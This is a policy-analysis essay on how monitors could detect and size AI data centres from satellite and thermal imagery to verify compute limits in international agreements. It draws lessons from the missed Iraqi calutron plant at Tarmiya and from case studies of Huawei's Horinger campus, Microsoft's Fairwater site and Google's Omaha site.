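The common explanation appeared in the press within months. According to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), American analysts had discounted calutrons because they were slow and inefficient, and most experts thought Iraq was pursuing centrifuges. Davis and Kay largely agree, calling the failure to consider EMIS "a major prewar intelligence error", but they also blame the IAEA and independent experts. They add that experts underestimated how much modern electronics could improve the old machines.

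The analysts judged the technology by its efficiency, but Iraq had other priorities. It had cheap hydroelectric power, and much of the design information had been public for decades. Iraq rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because buying the equipment might attract attention. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Proliferation* (1994) argues more generally that a state seeking nuclear weapons may prefer old, proven technology to the most modern kind. A monitor that expects every state to choose the best available design can therefore overlook a worse one that is easier to build.

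Expecting centrifuges may explain why analysts mislabelled Tarmiya, however, but it can't explain why they failed to recognise at least two sites where Iraq was working on centrifuges. *The Rashdiya Site* (2003), from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that nobody outside Iraq discovered the purpose of the country's principal centrifuge site before the war. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) quotes a Pentagon spokesman on another site, Furat, which produced centrifuges. The military didn't attack Furat because it took the site for a general industrial plant.

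Secrecy also helped hide Tarmiya's purpose. According to ISIS's *EMIS Procurement*, the Yugoslav company that built the site believed it would be a factory for heavy military equipment, which would also need a lot of electricity. The company's staff could not enter buildings after handing them over. Tarmiya needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies, but Iraq bought about 40, in small orders from seven companies, and copied some of them to make more itself.

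There were also institutional and political reasons. The IAEA's inspections covered nuclear material that states had declared, and its directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. Davis and Kay suggest that American support for Iraq in its war with Iran may have been another reason.

The programme wasn't completely invisible, either. Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues (2008), in *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, recount that an Iraqi engineer visited the CERN physics laboratory in 1979 and asked about building a large magnet. Gsponer, then a physicist there, inferred that Iraq was interested in calutrons, and in 1980 he wrote a paper that mentioned the risk. Erkman and colleagues also suggest that Western governments tolerated the programme because it was useful to them. The CERN visit doesn't establish that, but it shows that someone who took EMIS seriously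 could have suspected what Iraq was doing.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the common explanation. Analysts' expectations probably contributed to their misreading of Tarmiya, but secrecy and institutional weaknesses also mattered, and the available accounts don't show how much each contributed.

### How far the analysts resemble a detector

The mislabeling of Tarmiya is the closest parallel. Analysts compared an unfamiliar plant with the kinds of facility they expected and chose the nearest matches, a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. The Idaho classifier would make a similar error with an enrichment plant, because it can only output one of its four classes. In both cases, more examples of the expected designs wouldn't have helped much.

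Once the military knew that Tarmiya was important, the identical buildings at Ash Sharqat became suspicious too. A detector could likewise use a single confirmed site to search a whole archive of images for lookalikes, much faster than people could. This works only if the state repeats its design, as Iraq did with the Tarmiya plans.

The comparison is weaker on knowledge, because the analysts of 1990 had access to published descriptions of calutrons and chose to discount them. An image model with no examples of a design, and no other information about it, lacks even that knowledge. People can also reason about how a building's function shapes its appearance. Inspectors on the ground inferred the purpose of Tarmiya's main building from its power supply, layout and supporting equipment, although they had never seen such a plant in Iraq. A detector that learned only from labelled tiles has no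 comparable way to work out what an unfamiliar enrichment plant should look like.

The analysts also had evidence that no single image contains. They learned from the reaction to the rockets that Tarmiya mattered, and from the defector why it did. They could do so because they had already marked the site as worth watching, even though they were wrong about its purpose. If a detector gives such a site a score of 0.02, nobody will watch it. For a monitor, an alarm with the wrong label can be much better than no alarm, unless the label is something harmless like "warehouse". Idaho's planned workflow could skip a site altogether, because it would look for enrichment plants only after finding an unknown reactor, and a state that relies on enrichment, as Iraq did, may have no secret reactor to find.

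People and models also learn differently from a missed site. Developers can add Tarmiya to a training set, run the new model on old images and measure what changed. It was harder to control how analysts adjusted. According to the commission's *Case Study*, the surprise of 1991 strongly influenced their later judgments of Iraq, and some began to treat contradictory information as a sign of further concealment. In 2002, most US agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, largely because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that were better suited to rockets.

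## AI data centres that do not look like American ones

Analysts who look for AI data centres face a milder version of the problem that Tarmiya posed. They know which technology to expect, but they learned what it looks like from above mostly from sites in the United States. Their methods have also worked on Huawei's large campus at Horinger, China. The known exceptions include enclosed substations in China and the United Arab Emirates, but also a standard Amazon building, so American designs can cause problems too.

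### Telling a data centre from a warehouse

From above, a data hall looks like many warehouses, a large building with a flat and often pale roof. The cooling equipment outside sets it apart. A modern data centre gives off more than 50 times as much heat per square foot as an office, according to SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*, and much of the specialised machinery needed to remove that heat has to stand outdoors.

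Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that, in combination, distinguish a modern AI data centre from similar buildings:

- Cooling units stand around the building or on its roof. Most are rectangular with fans on top, which sometimes look like dark holes.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row of rectangular boxes along the building. Their exhaust stacks may be visible too.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with boxes and cables on top.

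The 2026 guide by the Federation of American Scientists gives similar advice. Generators have no fans, which helps distinguish them from cooling units, and a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

None of the three features is conclusive alone. A factory may have its own substation, a hospital has backup generators and a cold store has cooling units. A substation beside a data hall may also serve other nearby buildings, as the Federation warns.

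### Rules drawn from American sites

The Federation states that it drew its general patterns from American hyperscale data centres run by leading AI developers, and added some features from foreign sites. (It uses "hyperscale" for sites of at least 50–100 megawatts.) It calls the patterns guidelines, not strict rules. Epoch AI's database also consists mostly of American sites, although it accepts smaller sites abroad to make its coverage more balanced. The Federation's author helped to annotate Epoch AI's satellite images, so the two sources aren't independent, and their agreement on what to look for is weaker confirmation than it seems.

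The American bias exists partly because American sites are easier to document. Local governments in the United States typically put permits online, and an air-quality permit gives the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. An analyst can check an image of a site in Ohio against such a permit, but may have nothing similar for a site in Inner Mongolia.

Anyone training a detector would probably start with data like that in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), which compiled 403 large American sites and checked them against maps and imagery. Virginia, Oregon and Ohio account for 236 of them, or 59%, so the examples are concentrated even within one country. The data also don't show which sites run AI and which do ordinary cloud computing. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre by the specialised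 chips inside it, which don't show up in satellite images. A detector trained on the 403 sites would at best learn to find large American data centres in general.

### Where the features fail

When a site lacks one of the expected features, an analyst or a program may miss it or misclassify it. Labelling it a warehouse has the same effect as missing it, but labelling it an ordinary data centre is less harmful, because the site stays on a list that somebody can check.

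In China, substations are often inside a rectangular building, though Epoch AI notes that cables still come out of it. The Federation reports the same practice in the UAE and attributes it mainly to the hot, dry climate. Other reasons include noise and the use of gas-insulated equipment. A white-roofed rectangular building beside the Ajman site contains a power station, and an analyst could easily mistake a building like that for a small warehouse. The analyst would probably still identify the data centre itself if its cooling units and generators were visible, but that depends on how the analyst combines the three features.

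Suppose cooling units and generators are each visible at 90% of sites, open substations are found at 90% of sites in the source country and 20% in the target country, as in the earlier example, and the three features occur independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Recall in source country | Recall in target country |
|---|---|---|
| All three features visible | 73% | 16% |
| At least two visible | 97% | 85% |
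| Cooling units and generators visible | 81% | 81% |

A rule that requires all three features nearly stops working abroad, while a rule that accepts any two loses only 12 percentage points. The looser rule would also flag more factories and hospitals. An analyst who learns that Chinese substations have roofs can relax the rule, but a trained detector has no explicit rule to relax, and its developers may not know how much weight it gives to the substation.

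Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI, yet it has no obvious cooling fans outside. Koopmanschap and Barten, following Epoch AI, treat such fans as the key difference between data centres and other buildings. Amazon's design is therefore likely to be misclassified, perhaps as a warehouse or, if an analyst notices the generators, as an ordinary data centre with few AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. If so, the problem will matter less for new buildings than for existing ones.

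Epoch AI's researchers have worked around the problem by recognising Amazon's data centres from their shared design. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they examined images of a large part of the county and found freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. Like the identification of Ash Sharqat from Tarmiya, this method requires a known example of the design. The researchers also relied on a news report to choose which county to search.

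Backup generators are also becoming a less reliable guide to a site's power capacity. Operators often install enough backup power for the whole site, but Epoch AI finds that some install much less, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres. An analyst who estimated a huge campus's power from its generators could misclassify it as a much smaller site, though they would be unlikely to miss it altogether. This domain shift is happening over time within the United States, and could affect a detector trained on sites from 2022 even if it were used only in Virginia.

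Small sites can lack all three features. The Federation says that small and medium data centres may occupy existing buildings in cities or on commercial estates, without the distinctive equipment of a large campus. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. Each cooling tower at a Google site in Omaha can remove about 30 megawatts of heat, so a cluster of that size would need only a fifth of one. A few ordinary-looking cooling units on an office roof might be enough. A classifier would probably miss such a site, just as Clymer's failed to recognise four sites below 10 megawatts.

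A detection model that misses small sites could miss the training of a large model, because developers are learning to spread one training run over several locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each replace one with 100,000. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could afford it.

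### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Once analysts have identified a data centre, they can use its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw. Epoch AI does this with two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system has to remove along with the heat from the computers. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

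In an invented example, an analyst counts 40 units that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, a total of 60 megawatts. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, the IT power is 60 ÷ 1.2 = 50 megawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole site could draw 50 × 1.4 = 70 megawatts.

The number of cooling units can be counted in the image, but the capacity of each one is an estimate. Epoch AI estimates capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space, using models fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It has separate models for different kinds of equipment. A cooling tower releases heat by evaporating water and typically has a few large fans, while an air-cooled chiller has many small ones. According to the Federation, the small fans are generally distinct only in images with pixels smaller than 30 centimetres.

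A permit for the Omaha site provides a check on the model's estimate of cooling capacity. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. At the industry's standard conversion of 3 gallons per minute to one "tower ton", and 4,396 watts to a ton, this comes to about 212 megawatts.

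Epoch AI reports several error figures for the cooling model:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' specifications | True capacity up to twice or half the estimate |
| Two sites with known cooling capacity | Nearly perfect |
| Sites with another reference value, such as power inferred from the number of chips | Estimate between 77% and 118% of the reference |
| Additional analysis of IT power estimates | Within a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases |

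The range of 77% to 118% probably overstates the model's accuracy at unfamiliar sites. Epoch AI explains that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model using the reference data, so the range partly reflects how well the model fits sites that helped to shape it. The factor of 1.4 is a more cautious guide. It means that a site estimated at 100 megawatts has a true value between 71 and 140 megawatts in four cases out of five. That is precise enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a 10-megawatt one, but not to show whether a site has exceeded a limit by 20%.

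Combining several sources can narrow the range of power estimates. Six sources put the total power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the Federation gives a range of about 200–500 megawatts for Epoch AI's estimates, compared with a published figure of 300.

### Fairwater and the wrong kind of fan

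Epoch AI's researchers made a much larger error at Fairwater, Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin. They mistook the rows of fans for evaporative cooling towers, and the cooling-tower model gave a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water and remove less heat for the same fan area.

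They had found the site, knew who owned it and could see the fans, but they mistook dry condensers for cooling towers. The formula repeated the error for every unit on the site, which made the site look too large. If a monitor had used the figure to enforce a limit, the result would have been a false accusation rather than a missed site. The opposite mistake would make a site look too small and could hide a violation.

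The researchers noticed the problem because the answer was absurd. If the wrong model had only doubled the estimate, from 100 to 200 megawatts, they might not have noticed the error from the building's size. Checking an estimate against size also requires knowing how much power a building of that size normally uses, and that knowledge comes from the same mostly American examples. Fairwater is an American site, built by one of the world's best-known companies. In a country where operators choose different cooling systems, for example because water is scarce, analysts would have fewer familiar sites for comparison and often no permit they could use to correct their estimates.

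### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The best evidence that the method can work abroad comes from Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones (West, South and North) with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In high-resolution images, the buildings in the South and West zones have dense rows of cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Two buildings in each of these zones appeared complete, and the cooling model estimated the combined IT power capacity of these four buildings at 286 megawatts.

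The North zone looked very different. In an image from August 2026, one building there had three cooling towers and several small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to need more than ten times the industry average power for the same space. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

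Comparing the three zones with each other is more reliable than applying an American rule to a single Chinese building. They share an owner, a climate and a building design, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the start of land clearing in all three to October 2023. A large difference in their cooling equipment therefore probably means that the buildings contain different things.

Another possibility is that Huawei hadn't finished fitting out the North zone. Cottier and Bye point out that the cooling equipment there hadn't changed for at least six months, but cooling can arrive late. In the South zone, Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, which were in place by March 2026. An analyst who looked only at the earlier image would have underestimated the building. The judgement about the North zone is therefore convincing for August 2026 but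 could change, so a monitor would need to keep taking images.

The researchers also used images to work out which buildings were running. On one date, water vapour appeared to have condensed above some cooling towers. In other images, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which form when a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments and the fan turns in between. Cars parked outside Building 4 were another clue. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operating.

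Epoch AI put the campus's operating IT power at 170 megawatts, far below 286, because the fourth building had not started up and only about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area were reportedly in use. Epoch AI scales down its figures to match that percentage, which could not have come from the images. The images also could not identify the chips, so the researchers inferred them from Huawei's sales.

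The method may have transferred well because the equipment is similar. A Huawei design manual for AI computing centres labels a cooling tower, a diesel generator and an outdoor power module alongside the data hall, which is much like the American list. Epoch AI's satellite viewer also uses the categories cooling, backup power and substation for Horinger. This supports the earlier suggestion that large industrial facilities may look more alike across countries than houses do, at least when the owner isn't trying to hide anything.

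However, Horinger tested how well people can analyse a site they already know about. Huawei's documents describe servers intended mainly for training and running large models, an official ceremony marked the start of construction, and a local government announced the completion of a building. Cottier and Bye also mention a broad search of China's major data-centre hubs, in which they judged only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but an undeclared site could be outside those hubs. The estimate of 286 megawatts for Horinger is plausible but unconfirmed, because no one outside Huawei appears to have published the campus's true IT power.

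### The dispute over satellite images

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power in AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking how computing power spreads. As the Federation summarises their position, it is hard to determine the number of chips, the type of chip or the power consumption from an image. The Federation accepts that images can't show the chips inside a building, but replies that they are still valuable for checking visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for making broad estimates of capacity.

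The Ajman site supports that reply. On 21 April 2025, its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April had shown unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but anyone relying on its announcement would have misjudged the schedule by months. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

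The cooling model produced a useful estimate of capacity at Horinger, in a country that publishes little about such sites. This counts against the most sceptical view. But the researchers needed sales figures and an occupancy rate to convert that estimate into computing power, which is roughly what Heim and Pilz would have predicted.

The two sides are closer on whether anyone can find an unknown site, which matters more to a monitor. The Federation itself considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says AI data centres might have distinctive cooling, but expects that a state could hide the difference fairly easily. It also cites a 2024 estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' power consumption, so a search for data centres would mostly find sites without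 AI chips. It favours tracking the chips from the factory onwards and monitoring data-centre construction as a complement.

### What thermal images add

Thermal imagery could help with some of these exceptions because operators can't avoid producing heat, even if they move or cover their equipment. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Khazna announced a capacity of 100 megawatts for Ajman on a footprint of 100,000 square metres. At full power, the site would give off 1,000 watts per square metre day and night, about as much as strong midday sunlight delivers.

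SatVu has published a thermal image of a bitcoin-mining campus in Rockdale, Texas, with 3.5-metre pixels. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the company's claim that distinct heat patterns on rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards show which parts of the campus are active. That would be an advantage over an ordinary photograph, in which a finished but idle hall can look the same as a busy one. SatVu also says that changes in heat are often visible days or weeks before a company announces that a site is running.

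These claims come from the vendor, SatVu. It described the data as nearly real-time, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the satellite most likely took the picture in 2023, about two years before its release. The company also advertises monitoring regardless of weather, although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. At this resolution, one of the 5.5-metre fans in Omaha would span fewer than two pixels.

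Heat also shows that a site is using power, but not why. The Rockdale campus mines cryptocurrency, and an AI data centre could produce a very similar heat pattern. A monitor that searched for heat alone would also flag steelworks and cement kilns, which SatVu hopes to monitor in the same way. Thermal images are therefore most useful alongside photographs. A hall may look like a warehouse because it has no visible fans, like Amazon's, or because its substation is under a roof, but it deserves a closer look if it stays hot all night.

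The type of cooling could still mislead an analyst. An evaporative tower carries off much of its heat as water vapour, so its surface may be cooler than that of a dry unit doing the same work. A model that learned from the heat of dry-cooled sites might therefore underestimate a site with towers, the reverse of the Fairwater mistake. The Federation lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images to tell whether a site is operating, but the ones it describes were taken by drones, which a monitor could not fly over a closed state.

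### From analysts' rules to trained detectors

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hand-built formulas and people studying images. No one in these cases trained a detector on American data centres and measured its recall on Chinese or Emirati ones, so the conclusion that a trained detector would fail in the same places is an inference.

A detector trained on American images may miss data centres with enclosed substations. Open substations are a useful clue in those images, so the detector could come to rely on them, as in the earlier shortcut example. It also can't look up a permit or infer from the cables coming out of a plain building that there may be a substation inside.

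But a detector might ignore substations and rely on details that no guide mentions, such as hall spacing or road layout. It could then work on a site with a covered substation and fail on one that an analyst would find easy. Fairwater is even less direct evidence of how detectors fail. A detector that flagged the site because of its fans would have been right, since the researchers made their mistake later, when they identified the equipment and calculated its capacity.

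Tests on other industrial sites come closer to answering the question but do not settle it. *Aperture* (2026) tests facility recognition on 800 sites in India, the United States and China. The sites include steel plants, gas terminals, nuclear plants, oil refineries, power plants and sewage works, but no data centres.

A first test would take little work. The Federation gives coordinates for five data-centre sites in China, Malaysia, the UAE and the United Kingdom, and Cottier and Bye name three large ones in China. If a detector trained only on American sites found all eight, the result would be encouraging but would not rule out a substantial miss rate, because a detector with a true recall of 69% would find all eight about 5% of the time. If it found 50 out of 50, the same calculation would give a recall of at least about 94%, provided that the 50 were a fair sample of the designs in the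 countries where the monitor planned to search.

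## Unfamiliar chips and wrong estimates of computing power

A monitor can find a data centre, estimate its power correctly and still get its computing capacity badly wrong. This matters if an agreement limits capacity, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does in H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten list total operations and operations per second as other possible units. A satellite can't measure any of these. Analysts can estimate power from the cooling equipment, but the computing capacity each megawatt supports depends on the chips, which nobody can see from above.

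### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI usually takes its IT power figure from the cooling model described in the previous section, then applies three formulas:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

peak performance = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip

H100-equivalents = peak performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Power per chip is the manufacturer's rating for the AI chip alone. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server, and the IT overhead covers the rest of the computing equipment in the building. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two overheads into a single factor of 1.74. The number in the last formula is the H100's peak rate of 8-bit operations per second.

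Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and uses chips rated at 1,000 watts. Each chip needs 1,740 watts with overheads, so the site can run about 57,500 of them. Cottier and Bye put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 0.76 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's B200 at about 2.5. With the same building and cooling, the site would have about 44,000 H100-equivalents if its chips performed like the 910C and about 144,000 if they performed like the B200.

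Real chips also differ in how much power they draw, so H100-equivalents per megawatt is a useful figure for comparing sites. The table uses estimates that Epoch AI published between September and November 2026 for Huawei's Horinger campus, another campus in Inner Mongolia (Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*) and a Google site in Nebraska (Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*). Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs.

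| Site | Estimated chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Ascend 910C, some 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 |
| Omaha | Several generations of TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |

This is concept shift, because the same IT power corresponds to a different computing capacity at each site. As with the converted warehouses, collecting more images wouldn't help a monitor, because the difference isn't visible in them.

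Suppose an agreement limits each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A monitor that applied Omaha's ratio to Horinger would multiply 170 megawatts by 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt and estimate about 143,000. It would accuse China of exceeding the limit by 43% when the site was 19% below it. Suppose instead that a state secretly builds a 150-megawatt site with Omaha's mix of chips. The true capacity is about 126,000 H100-equivalents, but a monitor using Horinger's ratio would estimate about 71,000 and miss the violation.

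At Omaha's ratio, a site reaches the limit at 119 megawatts, and at Horinger's, it does so at 210 megawatts. Between those figures, the power estimate alone can't show whether a site has reached the limit. The monitor could assume the better chips and treat every site above 119 megawatts as suspect. This is reasonable if an alarm leads to an inspection, but much less reasonable if it leads straight to an accusation.

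The two ratios differ by a factor of 1.76, which is more than the error in most of Epoch AI's power estimates (four out of five are accurate to within a factor of 1.4). The errors can also combine. Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 for Horinger, so even their careful estimate could not show that the campus complied with the invented limit.

The chip doesn't explain all the variation between sites. Horinger's first building has a few older 910B chips, but the two that opened later have only the 910C, according to Cottier and Bye. Those two buildings have an estimated computing power of about 484 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 557 at Ulanqab, where Epoch AI assumes the same chip. The 15% gap must come from other assumptions about Horinger and Ulanqab.

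### Newer chips in similar buildings

The Omaha average hides a much larger difference between buildings. Epoch AI gives each building there the same IT power, but Google has filled or is expected to fill them with successive generations of chips.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 506 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 608 |
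| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,405 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,848 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,076 |

Building 1 has a lower ratio than the Ulanqab campus, so a monitor can't use one ratio for American sites and another for Chinese ones. The ratio depends on the age of the chips as well as their maker. Buildings 4 and 5 are speculative, since the land for them was still empty in May 2026, but the ratios for the first three buildings already differ by a factor of almost three.

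If the projections are right, the whole Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents at 395 megawatts in 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. A monitor that still used the 2026 ratio of 840 per megawatt would estimate about 332,000, little more than a third of the projected figure, even with the correct power. This domain shift happens over time at a single American site.

Trends across the largest sites also point to rising computing capacity per megawatt. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Over a year, power therefore grows by a factor of 2^(12/10), or 2.3, and capacity by 2^(12/7), or 3.3, so capacity per megawatt rises by about 43%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a faster rate of about 60% a year for the performance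 per watt of individual chips.

Horinger's ratio of computing power to electrical power is expected to fall, so raising the ratio by a fixed percentage every year would not work there. Epoch AI projects that the campus will have 141,000 H100-equivalents at 351 megawatts in early 2028, which lowers its ratio from 476 to about 402 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The ratio falls because Building 6 adds 135 megawatts but only 37,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will fill the building with the Ascend 950DT, a newer chip with about half the H100's peak 8-bit performance. Huawei made the silicon in this generation smaller, probably to get more working chips out of a less advanced factory process, according to Epoch AI's study of the company's plans.

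More efficient chips also increase the amount of computing power a search can miss. At the computing power per megawatt projected for Omaha's fifth building, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 51,000 H100-equivalents, five times the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use for a site that size. Two such sites could together exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents, and each would be at the limit of what a detector can find.

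### Peak arithmetic and useful speed

An H100-equivalent measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic performance relative to that of an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this measure for lack of a better one, but warns that memory and software are critical to a chip's performance in practice.

The conversion to H100-equivalents also depends on the number format. Epoch AI normally compares 8-bit performance, because it believes most training runs for leading models use 8-bit floating-point numbers. The 910C has no built-in support for these, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit performance instead, which gives the figure of 0.76. But the H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If a 910C had to do the same training run in 16-bit arithmetic, its peak rate would be only about 0.38 of the H100's 8-bit rate. For such a run, Horinger's 105,000 operating 910C chips would count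 as about 40,000 H100-equivalents, not 80,000.

Measuring by memory gives the opposite result. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers a cluster if either its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a 910C has 128, so by memory each 910C counts as 1.6 H100s, and Horinger's 105,000 would count as 168,000. Even if an inspector counted every chip correctly, they would exceed the invented limit of 100,000 when measured by memory, but not when measured by computing capacity.

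Training also requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips has almost twice the peak 16-bit performance of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 Blackwell chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, the Huawei system uses about four times as much power. Its performance per watt is therefore about half that of Nvidia's system, which helps explain why Huawei's sites have low ratios.

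The useful speed of Huawei's chips is probably lower still, because their software is less mature. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Software can make a large difference on Nvidia's hardware too. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same type of Nvidia system produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip, depending on the software that ran the model. An operator could therefore make a site several times more useful by changing its software, and neither satellite images nor a chip count would reveal the change.

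A site's computing capacity determines how quickly it could violate a cap on total computation. Assuming Horinger ran at 30% of its estimated peak, it would pass the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six hours. It would reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, in about 240 days. With Omaha's ratio, these times fall to about three hours and 136 days. An error about the chips hardly matters for the lowest cap, which any site of this size could exceed within hours, but for the highest cap it could make a monitor expect a violation months too early or too late.

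### AI chips or ordinary servers

All these conversions assume that the computing equipment consists of AI chips and what they need to run. A 170-megawatt site full of ordinary cloud servers would have no AI computing capacity in Epoch AI's sense, but applying Horinger's ratio would give an estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents. If half of the power went to AI chips, the correct estimate would be about 40,000. Cottier and Bye think it likely that Horinger serves a diverse set of users and applications, even if much of it is specialised for AI.

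Published records often do not show whether a site is used for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* looked for public evidence about individual sites and found 451 candidates for AI use, but only 181 met its criteria for equipment or buildings intended for AI. The paper does not label the others as non-AI sites, because a company may run AI at a site without publishing anything about it.

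To narrow down the rest, they trained a model on features such as power capacity, cooling, and the power drawn by each rack of servers. The training data contained confirmed AI sites and unlabelled sites but no confirmed negatives, an approach called positive-unlabelled learning. The researchers then turned the patterns it found into simple rules and tested them on companies that they had held out of the training data. Their measure was:

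enrichment = share of confirmed AI sites among those a rule selects ÷ share among all sites in the test

If 2% of all test sites were confirmed AI sites and a rule selected a group in which 10% were, the enrichment would be 5. That would help in deciding where to look first, but the other 90% of the group would still be unresolved. The researchers therefore describe the model as a screen, not a definite classifier.

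Holding out whole companies shows whether a rule works for an unfamiliar owner. But the test has the same bias as training on known nuclear sites, since a secretive owner may build differently from one that advertises its AI work. Several of the model's inputs, including rack density, can't be seen from above, so a detector that has only images would have less evidence. Very dense cooling is still a good clue, as the comparison between Horinger's zones showed.

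### Finding out which chips a site has

Epoch AI often infers which chips a site uses from its owner and opening date. It estimates which chips each company has acquired and normally assumes that they go into use about three months after their sale, or four at Horinger. If an analyst knows both a site's electrical power and its chips, the conversion from electrical power to computing power no longer depends on which country the site is in.

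The inference depends on the evidence about the owner, and Epoch AI lists ByteDance only as a speculative owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab. Chinese AI companies also still use Nvidia hardware when they can get it. If the campus held Nvidia's Blackwell chips instead of Huawei's 910C, a comparison of the two companies' systems suggests its capacity would be around 250,000 H100-equivalents, twice the current estimate.

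Sales totals can help check an estimate of computing power, because an estimate that requires more chips than the manufacturer has ever sold must be wrong. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips. Horinger's share would be about 11%, which is plausible. But sales data are much more useful for identifying chips' owners than their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78%) of 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, while the facilities it had identified housed only 15%. Epoch AI has since expanded its database, and in December 2026 it estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's operating AI capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

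Companies disclose their hardware inconsistently. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Among notable developers, only the Chinese company Zhipu AI had documented training on Ascend chips. A disclosure about a model's hardware also may not name the site where the developer trained it.

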